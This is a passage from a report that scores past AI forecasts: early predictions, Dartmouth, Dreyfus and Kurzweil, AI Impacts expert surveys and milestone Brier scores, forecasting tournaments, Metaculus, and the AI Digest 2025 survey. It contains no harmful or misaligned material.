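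Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this estimate was further away than the median in almost every survey since, most of which gave 30 to 40 years. It was also further away than the public predictions of the time. The cleaned-up collection contains six predictions from before 1980, and all six gave fewer than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been (½)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent.

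All of these early predictions can now be checked. The six public statements were wrong, as were the 17 computer scientists who chose 20 years or less. The 20 who chose 50 years were also wrong, unless machines had reached adult human level by 2022, which few people would say. The 26 who chose more than 50 years, 41 per cent of the 63 who answered, were right. This isn't a great record, but it contradicts the usual story that early AI researchers all expected success within a couple of decades.

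The poll's options were coarse, so someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. It is also unclear how the organisers chose the participants, or whether Michie ran the poll himself. But the poll collected 63 answers, far more than the handful of public predictions on which the usual story depends. Armstrong and Sotala's rule for surveys would count a poll like this as a single prediction, with no more weight than one person's remark.

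Sotala argued that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than those who volunteer a date. He compared Michie's poll with the rest of the collection, most of which is recent. AI Impacts objects that the two groups worked in very different circumstances, but adds that the gap would probably have been larger if Sotala had used only public statements from the same period.

Early dates get more publicity for several reasons. AI Impacts suggests in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that people are more likely to write about AI if they have something surprising to say, or if they expect it soon enough to worry about. People who compile predictions can add to the bias. The entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. (A machine passes if judges who converse with it in writing can't tell it from a person.) The original collection recorded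 the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, although Kapor's claim about the same year was equally clear.

To estimate the size of this bias, AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people. In Alexander Kruel's interviews, AI researchers gave a median date of 2062, 11 years later than the median in comparable public statements. AGI researchers gave 2031, two years earlier than in comparable statements. Across seven such comparisons, the survey dates were later than those in the statements about half the time and similar otherwise. AI Impacts based its estimate that the bias is less than a decade on these comparisons, which are rough and sometimes rely on very few statements.

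A larger bias may arise because optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, estimates that this makes AGI researchers' predicted dates earlier by at most roughly two decades, which is the gap between their predictions and those of other AI researchers. The gap between AI researchers and people outside the field is larger. It is hard to avoid this bias by relying on surveys, because about 80 per cent of those AI Impacts had found were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

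But AGI researchers might have given earlier dates because they knew more. AI Impacts accepts that it cannot rule this out, and the possibility looks more plausible now than when it made its estimate. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. If those forecasts are right, the AGI researchers' median of 2033 will have been closer than the other AI researchers' 2051, and correcting it for optimism would have made it less accurate.

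### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

A collection of dates leaves out the reasoning behind them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) looks more closely at five well-known cases and tries to judge each by what people knew at the time. Three of the cases contain forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

The earliest is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote it in 1955, proposing that ten people spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. They assumed that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely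 enough for a machine to simulate it.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal was very wrong but would have seemed the most reliable forecast available. Its four organisers were as close to AI experts as anyone could be in 1955. Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer, and Shannon had founded information theory. They divided the problem into parts and knew several of the difficulties. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so it was reasonable to think that understanding English, which any child can do, would not be much harder. In fact, tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers, a pattern AI researchers later named Moravec's paradox. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the organisers were mistaken in thinking that because they could capture a little of an everyday concept in a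 formal model, they could capture all of it.

"Very wrong" is a little harsh, because the organisers promised an advance on one or more problems, not a solution to all of them, and the forecast is therefore partly too vague to be proved wrong. Armstrong and colleagues also wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet accomplished any of the tasks. Machines now use language very well, but this came about sixty years later than the proposal's tone suggests, and nobody first wrote down a precise description of how language works.

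In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole field of AI in a paper for RAND called "Alchemy and AI". He described a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of 1965 would also end in disappointment. He argued that computers could not handle the ambiguity of human language, that people depend on context and unconscious processes to recognise things, and that computers work very differently from people.

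Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient". He had no background in AI, and they consider him no more than an intelligent outsider. A reader in 1965 who followed the usual rules for choosing whom to believe would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth group and ignored him. Armstrong and colleagues also think his criticisms might have improved AI research if he had been less hostile to the researchers.

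Dreyfus was right about the pace of progress over the next few decades. His claim about ambiguity has held up less well, at least if he meant it as a permanent limit on computers, because language models now routinely handle ambiguous sentences. He had good reasons to doubt the methods of 1965, but those reasons did not necessarily apply to methods developed later.

It is also hard to know how much one outsider's success should count, since outsiders who were wrong about AI in 1965 are mostly forgotten. A reader of Armstrong's forum post about the paper objected that people still discuss Dreyfus because he was partly right, and that a study of famous predictions will naturally turn up laymen who succeeded and experts who failed. Someone replied that Dartmouth is famous too, and was very wrong. That doesn't do much to answer the objection, because a famous failure by experts is what one would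 expect if the objection were right.

Kurzweil's predictions are better suited to scoring because he made so many. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Much of the reasoning depends on Moore's law, by which he means the steady growth of computing power. He presents this growth as part of a larger pattern that includes biological evolution. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009 and found that about half were right, which they thought surprisingly good for forecasts ten years ahead.

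Kurzweil graded his own predictions far more generously, counting 115 of 147 as entirely correct and only three as wrong. Armstrong and colleagues think this gap casts some doubt on his later predictions, since a forecaster who can't recognise his misses is unlikely to learn from them. Armstrong later asked a new group of volunteers to grade the predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half to be false. The forecasts for the second decade were therefore less accurate than those for the first, even though computers had improved steadily over the twenty years.

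Kurzweil was also unusually specific about method. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain by scanning it in ever finer detail and working out how each region processes information, then build machines on the same principles. Developers instead built the language models of the 2020s by training artificial neural networks, which are only loosely based on the brain, on enormous amounts of text. They did not need a detailed account of how the brain works. Kurzweil could therefore win his bet about the Turing test in 2029 with a machine whose design draws very little on the brain scans he expected.

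## Surveys of AI researchers, checked against events

AI Impacts has asked large numbers of AI researchers when AI will reach human level and when it will reach smaller milestones, such as winning at poker. It may take half a century to check a forecast of human-level AI, but a forecast about poker can be checked in three years. The researchers' answers about the smaller milestones therefore give a rough idea of whether they know how fast their field is moving.

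### The four surveys

Katja Grace has led four of these surveys. For the first two, she wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. For the third, she added four venues and wrote to about 20,000 people. She ran the fourth in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026.

The surveys' main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The figures below come from Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* in the magazine Asterisk, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, and Portfolio's Hungarian news report on the latest survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

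| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

(The latest survey drew 2,052 replies, but AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.)

The response rates are low. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation. AI Impacts replies that 15 per cent is normal or high for such a large mailing. It also says it paid participants and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Almost everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it.

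That reply is mostly about whether the sample is too worried about AI. But the known biases seem to make the survey's dates later than the whole field would give. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others. Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. If their staff expect faster progress than academics do, this also makes the survey's dates somewhat later than the field's.

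### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey listed 32 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Researchers estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to.

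Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He first converted each set of dates into a probability. Since a laboratory should be able to finish a feasible task within a year, he used the median answers to find the probability of each task becoming feasible within five and a half years, rounded down to the nearest percentage in the survey.

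For translating as well as a bilingual person, the median answers were 3 years for a 10 per cent chance and 7 years for a 50 per cent chance, so Levermore recorded a forecast of 10 per cent. He judged that AI could not yet do it, which gives a Brier score of (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. For writing simple programs in Python, the answers were 3 and 10 years, so he again recorded 10 per cent. But AI could do that, so the score was (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

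His verdicts fall out like this:

| Chance implied by the 2016 answers | Milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Levermore estimated by eye that the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and he judged that 10 had happened. Their average Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always forecasting 50 per cent. He called this "a fairly good job of forecasting".

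An older copy of Levermore's report gives the score as 0.19. The current figure is 0.21, because he reversed two verdicts after a reader challenged them. He had originally counted beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft as done, and explaining a machine's moves in a computer game as not done. Reversing both left the number of milestones counted as done at 10. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, since a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way. But the researchers had given explaining moves only a 10 per cent chance, so that milestone's score rose from 0.01 to 0.81. This raised the average over the 32 milestones by 0.025, from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

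To see whether the researchers were too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, Levermore moved all their dates and scored them again, with lower scores being better. Multiplying the forecast time to every milestone by 1.5 gave a score of 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ), and dividing it by 1.5 gave 0.29. Recalculating from his printed table and stated rounding rule gives lower scores, about 0.24 and 0.25, but the original dates still score best.

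The researchers' predicted dates had no large bias in either direction, though this is partly because their mistakes cancelled out. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

He also tested whether the researchers knew which milestones AI would reach first, by randomly shuffling their forecasts among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the real ones. But he shuffled only once, and that shuffle happened to score worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27.

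A harder baseline to beat is a forecaster who uses the researchers' total of nine milestones but doesn't know which nine, and so gives every task a 28 per cent chance. That forecaster would have scored about 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. Rounding doesn't explain this, because reading each probability off a straight line between the survey's dates also gives about 0.22. The researchers had a good idea of how many tasks AI would manage, but by this measure they showed very little knowledge of which ones.

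### How firm the verdicts are

Levermore thought that the true number of milestones met could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Several of his verdicts are easy to dispute:

- **Python.** The survey described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models had seen a great deal of sorting code in training, so one critic thought they should not count. Levermore replied that the restriction was on what the system receives when it does the task, and he counted them.
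- **Transcription.** OpenAI's Whisper was close to professional accuracy on English speech, and Levermore counted it. Readers tested it on a noisy recording with varied accents, as the survey required, and one thought it did worse than a typical person.
- **Translation.** One reader tried ChatGPT and thought it good enough. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they were better, and left the milestone as unmet. He admitted that this was weak evidence.
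- **Explaining moves.** He changed his mind partly because he had played Scrabble with ChatGPT and it explained its moves well.
- **School essays.** Levermore found no convincing example of a fully AI-written essay that had earned high marks. Alexander counted this milestone as met in 2023.

These arguments matter because a single verdict can change the score considerably. Counting either the essay or translation as met would raise it from 0.21 to 0.24, while rejecting either the Python or the transcription result would lower it to 0.19. A reasonable critic could therefore arrive at a respectable score or at one barely better than saying 50 per cent every time.

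Some tasks may be feasible even though nobody has tried them. The researchers gave a 90 per cent chance that it would be feasible within six years for AI to beat the best humans at Angry Birds, and by 2023 no program had done so. But laboratories had little reason to spend a year on the game. Levermore counted only publicly announced successes, so he probably undercounted what was feasible.

The milestones weren't independent either. Alexander and his fellow judges credited ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with five of them, all among Levermore's ten. If OpenAI had released it six months later, only five milestones would have been met by February 2023, against nine expected. Yet the Brier score would have improved to 0.14, because the researchers had thought three of the five credited to ChatGPT were unlikely.

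### The same questions in 2022

Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts himself and was even more impressed than Levermore. By his count, the median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the researchers' confidence interval. He was astonished that people in 2016 had expected AI to write high-school essays in 2023. He then looked at the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions word for word and had a similar response rate. About 6 per cent of its respondents had also taken part in 2016.

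AI had already reached some of the milestones that respondents in 2022 predicted for later years. The median respondent expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019. Alexander's judges agreed that this met the milestone. The respondents also expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python programs in 2025, but it could do both by 2021.

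People don't expect a survey about the future to ask about things that have already happened, so respondents may have assumed the question meant something harder. Alexander checked this explanation against the five milestones he credited to ChatGPT, which was released about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those milestones had been four, five, five, nine and ten years.

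He counted nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came on time or late. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so neither was possible when he wrote in 2023. More worryingly, eight of the nine came so early that the respondents had given them less than a 10 per cent chance of happening by then. Five of these came from ChatGPT and some others had already been achieved when the survey was taken, so they aren't eight separate failures. Even so, researchers in 2022 seem to have been badly informed about the state of AI outside their own specialities.

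The judging was inconsistent here too. Alexander's list for the 2016 survey marks transcription and making new video from a different angle as achieved, but his list for the 2022 survey marks neither as achieved. Counting both as achieved would make the 2022 forecasts look worse.

Alexander suggests that such similar groups did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because respondents choose a number of years that sounds right: about three for a task that seems easy, five to ten for one of medium difficulty, and fifty for a hard one. The medium tasks happened to be about six years away in 2016, but by 2022 they were months away or already done, and respondents still said five or ten years.

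The typical median date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. It would have stayed the same if researchers had fixed dates in mind, and moved six years later if they had only a fixed number of years from the survey in mind.

The 2016 answers support his explanation. In Levermore's table, 13 of the 32 milestones have the same medians for a 10 per cent chance (5 years) and an even chance (10 years). They include assembling any Lego set, writing a song that passes for one by Taylor Swift, and outrunning people in a 5-kilometre race. Researchers who had thought separately about robots and music would be unlikely to give the same numbers so often.

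This makes the good result from 2016 much less reassuring. A forecaster who says "ten years" about everything will look well calibrated in some periods and foolish in others, and the score from a single period isn't enough to tell that forecaster from one who understands the subject. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same every year, respondents could justify giving the same number of years in both surveys, but not giving a future date for something that had already happened. Still, the 2016 forecasts were made before the events, and most people outside the field would probably not have predicted AI-written essays by 2023. Alexander also found a weak positive correlation, of 0.1 to 0.2, between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to become able to do the tasks and the order in which it did.

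### Three milestones since then

Levermore's scoring stops in February 2023. The following check was done for this report and covers only three milestones, so it is much less thorough than his.

The essay milestone is the easiest to judge. ChatGPT and its successors write competent school essays, and even someone who accepts Levermore's doubts about early 2023 would now count the milestone as met. The 2016 survey's median forecast of 2023 was right, or nearly so.

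The Putnam competition is a very difficult mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, and the milestone was to do as well as the top competitors. In 2016 the median forecasts were a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and an even chance by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The result is the company's own, the questions were already public, and the system used a great deal of computing. But the milestone requires only that a well-resourced laboratory could do it, so it has probably been met, about 25 years before the 2016 median. The 2022 respondents' median of 2027 was far closer.

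Folding laundry, by contrast, has taken longer than expected. Researchers in 2016 gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well as the best humans by about the start of 2022, and a 90 per cent chance by 2026. Alexander still listed the task as unachieved in 2023, and respondents to the 2022 survey had moved the forecast to 2027. Several companies have since shown robots folding clothes, but these demonstrations do not establish that the robots match the best humans. Unless one does, the forecast has now missed its 90 per cent date.

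Researchers expected robots to master laundry almost thirty years before AI mastered the Putnam, but the Putnam seems to have come first. The Dartmouth group made a similar mistake by assuming that what is easy for people would be easy for machines. Three milestones are too few to judge the whole list, but this pair fits the pattern Levermore saw in 2023, when robotics was progressing more slowly than expected and work on a screen was progressing faster.

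A full scoring would be more informative now than it was then. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median date for even odds was exactly ten years after the 2016 survey, in 2026. The survey also asked some people how likely each task was within ten years, but Levermore could not grade those answers because they were not yet due. The 2023 survey added forecasts that come due a little later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents gave at least an even chance to each of two tasks by 2028: building a payment-processing site from scratch and writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one.

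### What changes when the question changes

AI Impacts asks the same question in different ways. In the "fixed probabilities" version, respondents get a probability and estimate the year by which an event will be that likely. In the "fixed years" version, they get a number of years and estimate the probability that the event will happen within that time. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so a large gap between the answers should come from the wording and not from differences between the respondents.

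In the 2016 survey, one group of researchers was asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their median answer was 40 years away. Another group was asked how likely it was within 40 years, and their median answer was 30 per cent. Consistent answers would have given 50 per cent. Answers about AI writing a top-forty song differed in the same way: one version of the question gave a 50 per cent chance within 10 years, and the other gave 27.5 per cent.

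According to the survey paper, people consistently give later forecasts in the fixed-years version. Levermore checked ten of the milestones and found this for only five. Forecasts for three were the same in both versions, and forecasts for the other two were earlier in the fixed-years version.

The gap is bigger between forecasts for HLMI and for the automation of all jobs. After answering questions about several particular occupations, respondents estimated when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace treated this as another way of asking about HLMI. If anything, full automation should come first, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. But in 2016 the median forecast was 2061 for HLMI and 2138 for all occupations, 77 years later.

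The gap has shrunk but remains. Portfolio gives the most recent dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, and reports that the authors do not know why they are still so far apart. The definitions may explain part of the gap. It may also be that people who have just thought about particular jobs remember how many awkward things each job involves. Alexander thinks that many respondents had no settled view. A computer vision researcher, for example, may never have considered when machines will do everything, and will make up an answer on the spot.

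Over eight years of remarkable progress in AI, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier. Asking the latest respondents about occupations instead of tasks gives a date 56 years later. Any single year quoted as "what AI experts expect" therefore depends mostly on which question they were asked.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range that covers the questions about both tasks and occupations. It suggests saying that experts think it unlikely (20 per cent) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80 per cent) by 2103. This range is harder to remember than a single year, but it describes the respondents' uncertainty much better.

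### The moving date for HLMI

Comparisons over time are safer than any single date, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* kept almost all the earlier questions unchanged. Reports differ slightly on the figures. Sarma and colleagues give the 2022 survey's date as 2060 instead of 2059, and Levermore gives the 2016 survey's date as 2056, which is the 40-year answer from the fixed-probabilities version alone.

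The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast date moved 12 years closer in fourteen months. ChatGPT came out in that interval. The 2023 survey also drew on more venues, which may have contributed a little.

Researchers had good reason to change their forecasts after seeing something like ChatGPT, but the size of the change suggests that the 2022 date was poorly supported. The 2022 respondents had been slow to notice what AI could already do, so part of the later change was probably them catching up. All three revisions also went in the same direction, which may mean that forecasters reacted too little each time. If so, someone who noticed the pattern could have improved on the survey by moving its date further in that direction. Three revisions are too few to be sure, especially as the first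 moved the date by only two years.

The 2042 date is also older than its publication suggests, because respondents gave it in December 2024, before DeepSeek's Putnam result and the other AI developments of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts itself advises treating the survey's forecasts as "rough estimates" and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

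## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

People usually answer surveys quickly and lose nothing by being wrong. Tournament organisers try to get more careful forecasts by offering prizes or publishing a ranking, asking for probabilities, and often letting forecasters read each other's reasons and revise their answers. If researchers in the 2022 survey did badly because they made up numbers on the spot, tournament forecasters should do better.

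In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, launched an early and well-known contest to forecast AI's scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best system at the time solved about 7 per cent of them. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, far below the actual score of 50.3 per cent.

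Sarma and colleagues write that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the results fell in "the far right tail" of their forecasts, among scores they had considered possible but very unlikely. In the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress. Perhaps the researchers learned more from the first miss because they understood what had caused it. But one better year is weak evidence, because a stronger language model raises scores on several benchmarks at once, so a single change of mind can correct a whole set of forecasts.

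### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger comparison of the two groups, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in June 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran it. Published accounts disagree on whether there were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse, but a post that the institute co-wrote gives 80 superforecasters. Participants spent four months forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so they rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

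By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four questions about AI, both groups had thought the actual outcome unlikely:

| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
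| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts did better, but neither group did well. If each row were a yes-or-no question, the experts would have an average Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82, while always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. The comparison is a little unfair because the results of these four questions were among the biggest surprises, and because the same wave of language models produced the three benchmark scores, so a forecaster with one wrong belief about language models would have missed all three.

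Both groups erred in the other direction on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

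In both fields, the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. They may have done better on AI because they know the subject, or only because people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it. The climate results make the second explanation hard to dismiss, though they come from only two questions.

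The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between an average participant and one in the bottom 3 per cent.

Individual participants still failed to beat either of two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". This is close to what Tetlock found with political experts, but the institute points out that the questions suited the rules. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Always predicting no change works well on such questions, but it would have done badly on the MATH benchmark.

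Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The medians seem to have beaten a forecast of no change, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat a forecast that the existing trend would continue. A median also can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI.

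### Short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs

The organisers also asked about the near future to help judge the long-term forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction by 2100, but people who forecast 2025 accurately might deserve more trust about 2100. The institute therefore compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

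Thirty-eight questions, many of them about hydrogen or weapons, give only a rough measure of how well a person forecasts AI, and a rough measure pushes any correlation towards zero. The tournament could therefore have missed a real connection between forecasting skill and views on AI risk. But neither side of the argument about AI risk can claim that this tournament showed its members to be the better forecasters.

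More questions resolve in 2030, and their results will show whether accuracy over eight years is any more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent.

### Questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts by a formula, has run tournaments on AI since 2018. The first, run with the AI Index (a project that collects statistics on AI), had 100 questions and drew 2,700 predictions in a year. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved, clearly better than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% on every yes-or-no question. Many questions were still open, and those that resolve first are often easier.

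A later tournament offered prize money, and its results were checked more carefully. An analysis from Open Philanthropy (2023), which had paid for the questions, covered the 69 out of 111 that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, users had assigned probabilities to the possible values of a quantity, such as a benchmark score or the number of papers published in a field. The author calculated how much of that probability lay below the true value. If forecasters are unbiased, the true value should fall near the top of their range about as often as near the bottom.

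Over all 69 questions, users' overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. They had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but this could easily be due to chance.

According to the analysis, these questions may not be enough to conclude that AI does better than people expect on tests and worse than they expect outside them. Some of the questions on computing power were about a list of the world's leading supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards.

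The forecasts were not very accurate either. The site's logarithmic score gives zero to a user who treats every answer in the allowed range as equally likely, and higher scores are better. Forecasts in this tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions on all subjects. About 70 per cent scored above zero. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic, and the biggest misses were not cases where a record fell the day before the deadline. Forecasts two years ahead did no worse than those less than a year ahead. Fye's team found otherwise for technology in general, but over a much longer range of horizons.

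AI questions seem to be harder to forecast than most. In 2023, Metaculus examined all 152 of its resolved AI questions and found that its users had done significantly better than chance, but worse than on other subjects. Crowd forecasts generally have a good record. An October 2026 EconoTimes article, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecasts broadly matched how often events happened across the 12 subjects, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

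### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey

Forecasters did better on benchmarks in a survey that asked about the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed their answers with the survey's organisers. The respondents were self-selected and unusual. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

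| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
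| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting values, the second is the score of o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the FrontierMath forecasts made before the announcement from those made after it. By the end of 2024, the score had already passed the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. The overall forecast of 40 per cent looks almost perfect, but it owes much to people who had just seen the score jump to 24 per cent.

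Epoch AI considers the forecasts mostly right on benchmarks and calls the OSWorld forecast "fairly close". It wrote this when it thought the best OSWorld score was 66.3 per cent. It later corrected the figure to 72.6, so the forecast was off by almost 13 points. The RE-Bench result is a little uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks that untested stronger models might have scored higher. A few respondents forecast scores above the highest that the benchmark's designers thought possible, probably because they hadn't checked that limit.

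The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Among the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, some said that the problems were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts attention from regulators. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was too high. Respondents reasoned, sensibly, that companies were working hard to improve their scores on it, and that benchmark scores often climb quickly to near the maximum once they start rising.

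The survey also had questions about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65 per cent for the ability to act independently and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question can't be scored.) The average Brier score on these three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are very few, and the forecasts were partly about what OpenAI would decide to announce.

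The most striking error was in the revenue forecasts. The question asked about "annualised" revenue, which is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year, but some respondents may have thought it meant total sales in 2025. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the error. The survey gave the starting figure as annualised revenue too, and of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine mentioned annualised revenue and only two clearly meant total sales for the year.

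An outdated baseline explains more of the underestimate. The $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of the year the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below $30.4 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, which hardly any respondents had thought likely, even though the group was more excited about AI than almost any other.

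The respondents were right that public concern would rise, but they expected it to reach about three times the actual level. Epoch AI suspects that many picked a small round number without much thought. A handful forecast more than 5 per cent, some because they expected job losses to alarm the public.

As in the 2022 tournament, people's beliefs about the distant future did not predict how accurate their forecasts were. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores but were about as accurate overall as people who expected it later.

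### Ranges that are too narrow

A median forecast can be close to the truth even when the individual forecasters are much too confident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, showed this before the outcomes were known. Late in 2024 he asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For numerical questions, he asked for a range that the reader was 90 per cent sure would contain the answer.

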